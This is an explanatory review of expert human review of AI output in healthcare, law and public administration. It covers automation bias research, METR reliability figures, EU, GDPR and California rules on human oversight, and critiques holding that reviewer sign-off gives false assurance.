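# Expert review of advanced AI in high-stakes decisions, its reliability and who answers for it

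## What expert review of AI output is

In expert review of AI output, a qualified person examines what an AI system has produced and can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist checks software's reading of a scan before the result reaches the patient's doctor, a lawyer checks a machine-drafted filing before it goes to court, and a caseworker checks a recommendation to refuse a benefit before the letter goes out. AI plays a growing part in healthcare, law and public administration (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*), and a professional's approval is the common safeguard in all three.

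The reviewer is the person who checks the AI system's output. The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a benefits agency.

Experts check AI output partly because AI systems fail where people would not expect them to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged" because the leading ones answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics yet struggle with tasks as simple as counting the objects in an image. People usually trust a colleague who handles hard cases to handle easy ones too, but that inference is unsafe with these systems.

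### Review, sampling, monitoring and shutdown

Expert review is one part of human oversight, the set of controls people keep over an AI system. Four of those controls are easy to confuse.

| Control | What a person examines | When | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Every output | Before it takes effect | That output |
| Sampled review | Some of the outputs | After they have taken effect | The estimate of how often the system errs, and so the decision to keep using it |
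| Monitoring | The running system: alarms, error trends, shifts in the incoming data | While it runs | Whether to call for help or take over |
| Shutdown | Whatever has raised concern | At any time | Whether the system runs at all |

Only case-by-case review can stop a particular wrong output from reaching a particular patient, but it is poorly suited to detecting that a whole system has gone wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, commercial software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors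 and nurses had been responding to those alerts all along, but they could not work out the error rate by seeing one patient at a time.

The value of being able to shut a system down depends on what happens next. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms, made this point about factories and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends shutting a process down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to stay up while somebody works out the fault. Hospitals fall between these two cases. Switching off the software that reads scans harms nobody directly, but it sends every scan back to the radiologists, and there must be enough of them to take the work.

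"Continuous human oversight" can mean either monitoring or case-by-case review. On a flight deck or in a power station, it means monitoring, where a person watches the running system and steps in when needed. In medicine, law and public administration, where output arrives as separate cases, it usually means case-by-case review. A hospital could provide either without the other. People cannot literally watch continuously. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour for effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens.

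Human oversight can also be extensive without any expert review. Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of software that screens for diabetic eye disease and gives its result without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. People can still test such a system, check samples of its results and withdraw it.

### One scan, from output to signature

Screening mammography, which uses X-rays to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms, is one example of expert review. The software analyses the images, marks a region and suggests a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologist looks at the marked region and the tissue the software left unmarked, compares the images with the woman's earlier mammograms and reads the notes. She accepts the category, changes it or dismisses the mark, then writes and signs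 her report. The clinic acts on that report, either calling the woman back for more tests or waiting until the next screening round.

Expert review is everything that happens between the software's output and that signature. The signature does not prove that any review took place. As Sánchez points out, a clinician can satisfy a rule that requires a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it, and the signature looks the same as it would if they had examined it.

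The radiologist's signature means something only if she has evidence that does not come from the AI. Here she has the images and the earlier mammograms. If the software had produced only a risk score from data she could not inspect, she would have nothing to check it against. The evidence must also be accessible. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) set the standard as information that a person with the right expertise, making a full effort, could recognise as contradicting the output. Records on a server that nobody on the ward can realistically open do not meet it. An explanation that the software generates for its own answer is also weak evidence because, as Sánchez notes, such explanations are often approximations computed after the prediction. They can raise trust without helping anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

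She also needs to be able to read a mammogram herself, and to keep that skill. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback, and retrieve it less well the less often they use it. The operators of her day could supervise automatic plants because they had once run plants by hand, and she doubted that their successors would have the same skill. The same worry applies to a trainee who has never read a scan without the software's marks on it.

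Jovchevski and colleagues treat mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload as a separate kind of failure, which has little to do with how the operator regards the machine. They cite reports that Israeli analysts approved targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths are explained by wrongful use of the system rather than by the analysts' state of mind.

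Finally, she needs the authority to refuse, and she needs to be able to use it without being penalised. NarxCare is American software that helps doctors judge the risk in prescribing opioids. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers" and risk their reputations or even their licences. The same paper cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom had a low opinion of tools that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because a decision that followed the tool carried less professional risk. People in these positions can defer to a tool without trusting it too much, because deferring is a sensible response to their incentives, and more training would not change that.

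### Automation bias

A reviewer who has all of this can still go wrong by relying too much on the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist accepts the software's grading of a mass as benign although its ragged edge is visible on the image. An omission error is missing something because the software didn't flag it, as when she passes over an unmarked tumour that she would have found unaided.

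The idea grew out of industrial control and aviation. Bainbridge did not use the term, but her paper contains much of the reasoning. She observed that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that same operator to watch the automation and handle whatever they could not automate. People are bad at watching. The deeper problem is that the designers installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator, using more variables and more exact criteria, so he cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant adopted the computer because human judgement was inadequate, he has no sound basis for doing so. She concluded that the designers had given him "an impossible task". She did not expect record-keeping to help much, since people can write down numbers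 without noticing what they are.

Her operator had a harder task than the radiologist. He had to watch a continuous process at the machine's speed, while the radiologist has a still image and can take as long as she needs, if the hospital lets her. The argument applies to expert review to the extent that the AI's work becomes too fast, or too far beyond the reviewer's ability, for her to repeat it.

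Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation by Kathleen Mosier and others in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75% made that mistake, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Later in the decade, *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a shortcut, or "heuristic replacement", for vigilant information seeking.

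Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same study. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and also had to respond to gauges and to markers on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always right.

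Of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students who had to watch the instruments themselves missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though each contradicted a gauge or map they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

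Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the study as a warning about modern cockpits. That was a stretch, since the participants were students at a desktop computer, and the article left out that the aided group did better overall. That group gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid helped on the many ordinary events by more than it hurt on the twelve where it failed. An aid can therefore produce a net gain despite automation bias, but the gain shrinks as the aid fails more often.

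Too much trust doesn't seem to explain automation bias among Skitka's students, who guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on automation bias and research on complacency, the slack monitoring of a machine that usually works. The two had mostly been studied separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that limited attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they did for Skitka's students, who had to work a joystick while watching four panels.

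Divided attention describes a radiologist at a workstation less well, since she has one task. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in such single-task settings, including cancer detection on scans and the reading of heart traces, so divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, the reviewer never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, which they regard as misplaced deference, she consults it and may even form her own correct view, but defers to the machine anyway. Prompting a reviewer to look again does little to correct the strong form, because she has already consulted the evidence.

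Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to discount a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than they do. A fair test of review therefore measures both the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she replaces with a wrong decision. The detection rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but also discard every correct answer.

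### Blame, explanation and payment

Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists forty seconds to read each mammogram. One mammogram shows a visible tumour, but the software marks nothing, the radiologist signs a normal report, and the tumour goes untreated for a year.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Much of it may belong to the manager who set the pace, or to the developer if it knew the software missed tumours of this sort. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. That falls on the radiologist, whose name is on the report, even if she deserves little blame. Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate for harm, and it may fall on the hospital even though nobody in its management saw the scan.

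Proceedings over both liability and accountability have begun in Britain. On liability, NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. On accountability, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

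This radiologist is accountable for far more than she is at fault for, so she may be what Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Some philosophers think there can also be a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the machine did.

### Two questions and three positions

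Arguments about expert review often confuse whether it reduces errors with whether it provides someone to answer for the errors that remain. Review can do one without the other. An anonymous second reader might catch many mistakes and never have to account for one. A doctor who countersigns everything unread catches none, but still gives the patient someone to hold responsible. A stricter test of error reduction is whether human and AI together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. A reviewer who improves the AI's output in some cases but worsens it in others may not achieve it.

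Defenders of case-by-case review hold that a qualified person should approve every high-stakes output before it takes effect, to catch mistakes and to answer for the decision. Sceptics hold that reviewers let too many errors through and that their approval makes the process look safer than it is. Advocates of withdrawal hold that once a system has proved reliable on a task, sampled review and monitoring should replace case-by-case review of that task.

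## The case for expert approval of every high-stakes decision

In June 2026 the House of Delegates, the policy-making body of the American Medical Association, adopted a set of policies on AI in medicine. The AMA describes AI as an "assistive tool" and considers physician oversight essential wherever AI is used in a patient's care. Its policies are most specific about health insurance. American insurers often will not pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their approval first, and many now use software to handle the requests. The AMA opposes replacing a physician's review of these requests with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind each refusal, and it wants audits every year and after any significant change to a model, its training data or the guidelines.

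Doctors have a stake in requiring expert approval because they lose work and authority if software replaces their review. They also have complaints about refusals. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians worried that AI was leading to more refusals and 75% said that refusals had increased over five years. These figures measure what doctors believe and don't show that AI caused the refusals.

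Some people who build diagnostic software take a similar view. Antony Gitau, whose doctoral research is on software that classifies bone marrow cells, argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) that the clinician should remain "the locus of both decision-making authority and accountability". He expects time pressure and lost practice to weaken clinicians' review, but he still thinks review is the right arrangement.

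Four of the main arguments for this position concern errors. The fifth concerns what an institution owes to the person its decision affects.

### Capability and reliability

An AI system can succeed at a hard task often enough to impress people and still fail too often to be relied on. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes figures that show the difference. For a set of mostly software tasks, its staff estimate how long each takes a skilled professional, usually by paying people to do it. They then run AI models on the same tasks and fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two points on that curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model has an even chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four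 times in five.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview joined METR's chart in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Blockchain News reports its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, but the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, so the true gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be wider than reported.

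An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed an even larger gap on an older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% success rate only on tasks lasting 27 minutes. The longer time was a record, while the shorter one was about the same as for older models.

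No hospital would accept one failure in five, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons give a rough estimate, because METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. For Mythos Preview, those horizons are 16 hours and 3.1 hours, so the slope is ln 4 ÷ ln(16 ÷ 3.1), or about 0.84. The estimated 99% horizon is 16 hours ÷ 99^(1/0.84), or about four minutes.

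That is an illustration, not a measurement. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the straight-line assumption. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, and the extrapolated figure falls within that range.

The main objection to this argument also comes from METR, which finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates and expects the same at stricter thresholds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate a fivefold gap closes in nine or ten months, so unreliability on any given task is only temporary. Progress has not obviously slowed since. In November 2026, METR staff published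 an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

If the trend holds, a system that needs checking on a given task this year may not need it next year. Defenders can reply that deployers will by then be giving it longer tasks, on which it will again be unreliable.

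Supporters of expert approval can also argue that AI failures are hard to predict. METR estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes. It ran the model several times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer can learn to keep a system away from tasks it always fails. But when results vary between attempts at the same task, an average score doesn't identify the bad attempts, so somebody has to check the work.

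A system could flag its own doubtful cases if its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Gitau gives the example of a cell that software scores as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. A program that reports only the more likely label hides how close the scores were. Reporting the percentages would help, but he notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to some wrong answers. A reviewer who checked only the flagged cases would miss those errors.

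### From the test set to the ward

Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by the proportion of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Gitau uses it to show that a good test score for software can mean little. Plasma cells may be only 1 to 15% of the cells in a smear at first assessment. On a smear with 5%, software that labelled every cell as something else would be 95% accurate but miss every plasma cell. Better measures exist, but software with a good average score can still fail on one subtype, such as the plasmablastic cells that are most common in aggressive disease.

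The labels used to test the software are also uncertain, because experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. Taking a majority vote removes that disagreement from the record. A score of 94% means the software matched the labels on 94% of one test set, under particular imaging conditions. Another hospital, with different patients and equipment, can't assume the same figure.

General-purpose models also perform worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. METR notes that its tasks are "cleaner" than real labour, and that the performance of AI agents drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use to estimate task lengths at 80% success. He arrived at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests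 and faulty tools. By his calculation, estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR times workers who are new to the job, and an insider would finish sooner, but Naam reckons that METR's explanation would account for perhaps a tenfold gap at most.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller version of the same check by giving six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

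All this evidence shows that deployers should test a system in the setting where they will use it. The main weakness of the argument is that the evidence doesn't show that somebody should approve every output. Clinicians responded to the Epic sepsis alerts without discovering how unreliable they were. A hospital would learn more about new software's error rate by running it on a few thousand of its own past cases than by having its doctors approve individual outputs for months.

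The disagreement among specialists also weakens the case for review. If two haematologists would classify the same cell differently, the reviewer's judgment is not a fixed standard either. Defenders can still argue that local testing reflects the hospital's conditions only on the day of the test. Scanners and patients change, and until somebody repeats the test, the reviewer is the only check on each result.

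### What the expert knows

A radiologist may know that a woman had breast surgery last year, and that scar tissue can look like a tumour. A caseworker may know that a claimant missed two appointments because he was in hospital. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after an example that Paul Meehl used in 1954. A formula may accurately predict whether a professor will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

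Naam puts the gap between METR's newcomers and an insider at up to tenfold, which gives some idea of how much context matters. The figure is for software, but much of a doctor's or caseworker's advantage also comes from knowing the history, the local habits and the things nobody wrote down.

The software can be given some of the information it lacks. If a past surgery is in the patient's record, a program that reads the whole record is less likely to overlook it than a doctor with ten minutes. The expert's advantage then shrinks to what she learns by examining or talking to the patient. The argument that experts know things the software doesn't is therefore stronger for a family doctor who has treated the patient for years than for an insurer's physician who works from the file alone and may know nothing extra.

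Information is also useful only if the reviewer gives it the right weight. People see reasons to make an exception where there are none, and an expert who too often overrules a good system does harm.

### One fault, many patients

Radiologists have different weaknesses, but if a hospital group gives them all the same software and they rely on it, they come to share its weaknesses. Gitau describes one way this can start. When one person labels the training images, the software learns that person's version of the diagnostic standard. A habit that once affected one laboratory then spreads to every laboratory that uses the product. An update can also introduce a new fault everywhere on the same day, which is a good reason for the AMA's demand for new audits after significant changes.

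Suppose software reads 50,000 mammograms a year and misses a particular type of tumour in 200 of them. If nobody reviews the results, all 200 women receive false reassurance. If radiologists review every mammogram independently and catch the tumour six times in ten, the number falls to 80. This benefit depends on their independence, because radiologists who defer to the software repeat its errors. Experiments are needed to establish how often reviewers actually catch errors.

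Critics answer that a uniform fault is easier to fix than a hundred individual ones, because a developer can correct the software once for all later readings. Case-by-case review may also be a poor way to discover the fault. In the example, each of the hundred radiologists would see two such tumours in a year and would have little reason to suspect a pattern. Sampled review pools the cases, but it has trouble with rare faults too. A random sample of 1,000 mammograms would contain about four of the 200 tumours, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

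This argument therefore supports both expert review and pooled records. Review protects some patients while the fault is undiscovered, and pooled records give the hospital its best chance of finding it.

### Reasons, and somebody to contest them with

A woman who is refused a disability benefit wants to know why, and she may want to object that her file contains a mistake or that the rule should not apply to someone in her position. She has a claim to an explanation and a chance to object whether or not the refusal was correct. The AMA makes the same demand on behalf of patients when it says that insurers should disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed a refusal. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that human oversight can serve.

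This argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake. It would always do what it is capable of, work equally well on new patients and in new places, and have no fault to repeat. The expert might still know things that the software didn't, but none of them would change the answer. The reasons for review that depend on mistakes would no longer apply. The woman still wouldn't know why the agency refused her or what she would need to change to qualify, and she would have no one to hear her objection that the rule is unfair.

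In many of these decisions, it isn't clear what perfect accuracy would mean. Whether a patient has a tumour is a question of fact, but whether a treatment is "necessary" or a claimant had a good excuse is partly a judgement that somebody has to defend.

The usual objection is that the agency can meet this claim without reviewing every decision, by letting the software decide and then giving a written explanation and a hearing to anyone who asks. Most people who receive what they applied for will never ask. Prior approval may not produce reasons either, since a caseworker who signs a recommendation she doesn't understand can't explain it any better than the software can. Some people would also prefer a correct decision from a machine to a mistaken one from a courteous official.

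Defenders of expert approval argue that review after a complaint is not enough. A reviewer who first sees the case at that point has to explain a decision that no person made, and she is under pressure to justify it. A later hearing is also little use when the decision can't be undone, as with an operation or a missed chance to treat a cancer.

The second answer is convincing for irreversible decisions but much less so for a benefit payment that the agency can backdate. So the argument that would hold even if the system were perfect is also the one that least clearly requires an expert to approve each output. The arguments from error support checking individual outputs, but they weaken as systems improve.

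### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, including medical diagnosis, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and some uses in courts. Article 14, which deals mainly with design, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

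Article 14 also requires the developer to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and often followed it anyway, so a warning in the manual may not change much.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, which a hospital could satisfy through monitoring. It does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

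Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. For many of the listed uses, including credit and benefits, it must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

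The radiologist in the earlier example needed authority and competence, among other things. Neither article specifies how much time she should have for each case, although a generous reading of "support" might include time. Neither sets a detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. Teodorescu and colleagues observe that the approach assumes people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, and that research has often found they do it badly. A deployer could appoint a trained person with full authority to refuse, satisfy Article 26, and never find out whether she notices errors.

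None of this binds deployers yet. An amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring and public benefits. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which is how most diagnostic software becomes high-risk.

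### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law), already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

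The reviewer is legally important because the ban covers only "solely" automated decisions, so a decision with a real human contribution falls outside it. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that this contribution must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

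In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what counts as an automated decision (case C-634/21). The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would not have the information people needed and the agency would not have to provide it.

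The ruling focuses on how much the machine's output determined the result rather than on whether a person was involved. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so a bank employee's involvement could not decide the question. The Court did not say how heavily a decision-maker may rely on a score before she has "drawn strongly" on it.

Agreement rates can't show whether a reviewer is checking the outputs. A reviewer who accepts 99% of them may be signing without reading, or she may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. Telling the two apart requires looking at how she handled outputs known to be wrong, which Article 22 doesn't require.

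### Senate Bill 1120 in California

California's law is narrower and more demanding. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity.

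The statute also requires the reviewer to consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The software may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients. This is close to the argument that the expert has knowledge the system lacks. That argument is weaker when the insurer's doctor has only a file, so the legislature required the doctor to consider the recommendation of the clinician who has seen the patient.

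The ban mentions only decisions to deny, delay or modify care, so software could approve a request without breaching it. Read literally, though, the rule that only clinicians may determine medical necessity covers approvals too. Treating approvals differently would make sense if the aim is to protect patients, since an insurer's mistaken approval rarely gives the patient reason to complain.

Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and open it to inspection by state regulators. The bill sets no minimum time for the physician's review. It also does not require insurers to record how often their physicians reject the software's recommendations, or to check whether those rejections were correct.

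## The case that expert review gives false assurance

California's law and the EU's AI Act both rely on a qualified person to catch the software's mistakes, but neither requires anyone to measure how many that person catches. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, compared 41 laws, bills, guidelines, court rulings and manuals from around the world with research on how people use algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He argues that requiring it anyway does harm, because it makes faulty systems easier to adopt and shifts blame away from the officials who chose them. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his argument applies to expert review.

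### What the 41 documents ask for

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and many of them follow Article 22 of the GDPR. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule through nominal human involvement, such as having somebody click "approve". In courts and child welfare, a person usually made the final decision anyway, so the rule didn't apply. Most of these laws also let people ask for human review afterwards, but people have to know about that right, and by then the decision may already have hurt them. The SCHUFA ruling, which came after Green's paper, closes part of this gap in the EU for scores that largely settle the outcome.

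Another fourteen documents stress human discretion. Ten of them concern American tools that predict crime or child neglect. The makers and users of these tools present the judge's or social worker's freedom to disagree as a safeguard. Green cites evidence from practice that casts doubt on this safeguard. Police in London thought face-recognition matches were right three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

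The figures on release are weaker evidence than Green suggests. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice has made a mistake only if that person was safe to release, and a count of overrides doesn't show whether they were. The racial difference at equal scores is harder to excuse. Green also cites contrary evidence from a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's erroneous scores.

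The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but together they say a reviewer should have the power to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have the power to disagree and often use it badly. He cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

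Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the review is a formality. Green thinks agencies should worry about frequent disagreement instead, because they should improve or stop using an algorithm that a person often needs to overrule.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, as long as they used their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless.

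That contradiction doesn't affect all review, since a radiologist can let one of the software's marks change her mind and dismiss the next. But the Court relied on the judge to address its doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, when it could have demanded better evidence about the tool.

### Who benefits from a weak check

Green thinks ineffective review is worse than useless, because legislators and the public accept systems they would otherwise reject when they are promised a human check. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people complained, it described the output as a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the algorithm's good results while holding its staff responsible for bad ones.

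The second half of that pattern occurred in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for how they had investigated, and the chief said that face recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. They had deployed a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the officers' position fairly well, although they had more control over the arrest than the term usually implies.

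Critics still make this complaint about newer AI. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, quotes two of them from 2026, including Nicolas Spatola, who calls the human in the loop "procedural theater".

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay sums that ruined them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a risk model from 2013 to score applications, with Dutch citizenship as one of the factors. Applications with high scores went to an official for manual review, but the official did not learn why the model had scored them as risky.

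A reviewer in that position has the file but doesn't know what to look for in it. If she finds nothing wrong, she can't tell whether the model made a mistake or she missed something. The flag itself becomes a reason to suspect the applicant, and clearing the applicant carries a risk that confirming the flag does not.

A list of the factors behind the score would have given the official something she could judge for herself. Someone who learns that an application scored highly partly because the applicant is foreign can see that this is no evidence of fraud. Green's evidence that explanations often increase misplaced trust does not show that the list would have been useless, because listing the factors helps in a different way from a fluent account of why the model is right.

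But better review would not have prevented all the harm. For years the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing payment record. A careful official who found a real but trivial mistake could still have ruined a family by applying that reading. Green makes the same point about algorithms with an unjust purpose, where a reviewer who catches every error only helps them run more smoothly.

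### Mistaken assumptions about the reviewer

Officials elsewhere did have formal power to refuse. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes twelve assumptions that make oversight look safer than it is. Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, wrote the briefing, but it does not state the watchdog's policy, and it takes several of its examples from press reports. Three of the assumptions matter most for qualified reviewers.

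The first assumption is that people with the right to override a system will feel able to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Doctors who fear that NarxCare will flag them are in a similar position.

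*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds a similar gap in European law. The Act requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but the paper argues that this duty neglects how design and working context contribute to the bias. A warning from the developer would have done little to help a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden changes.

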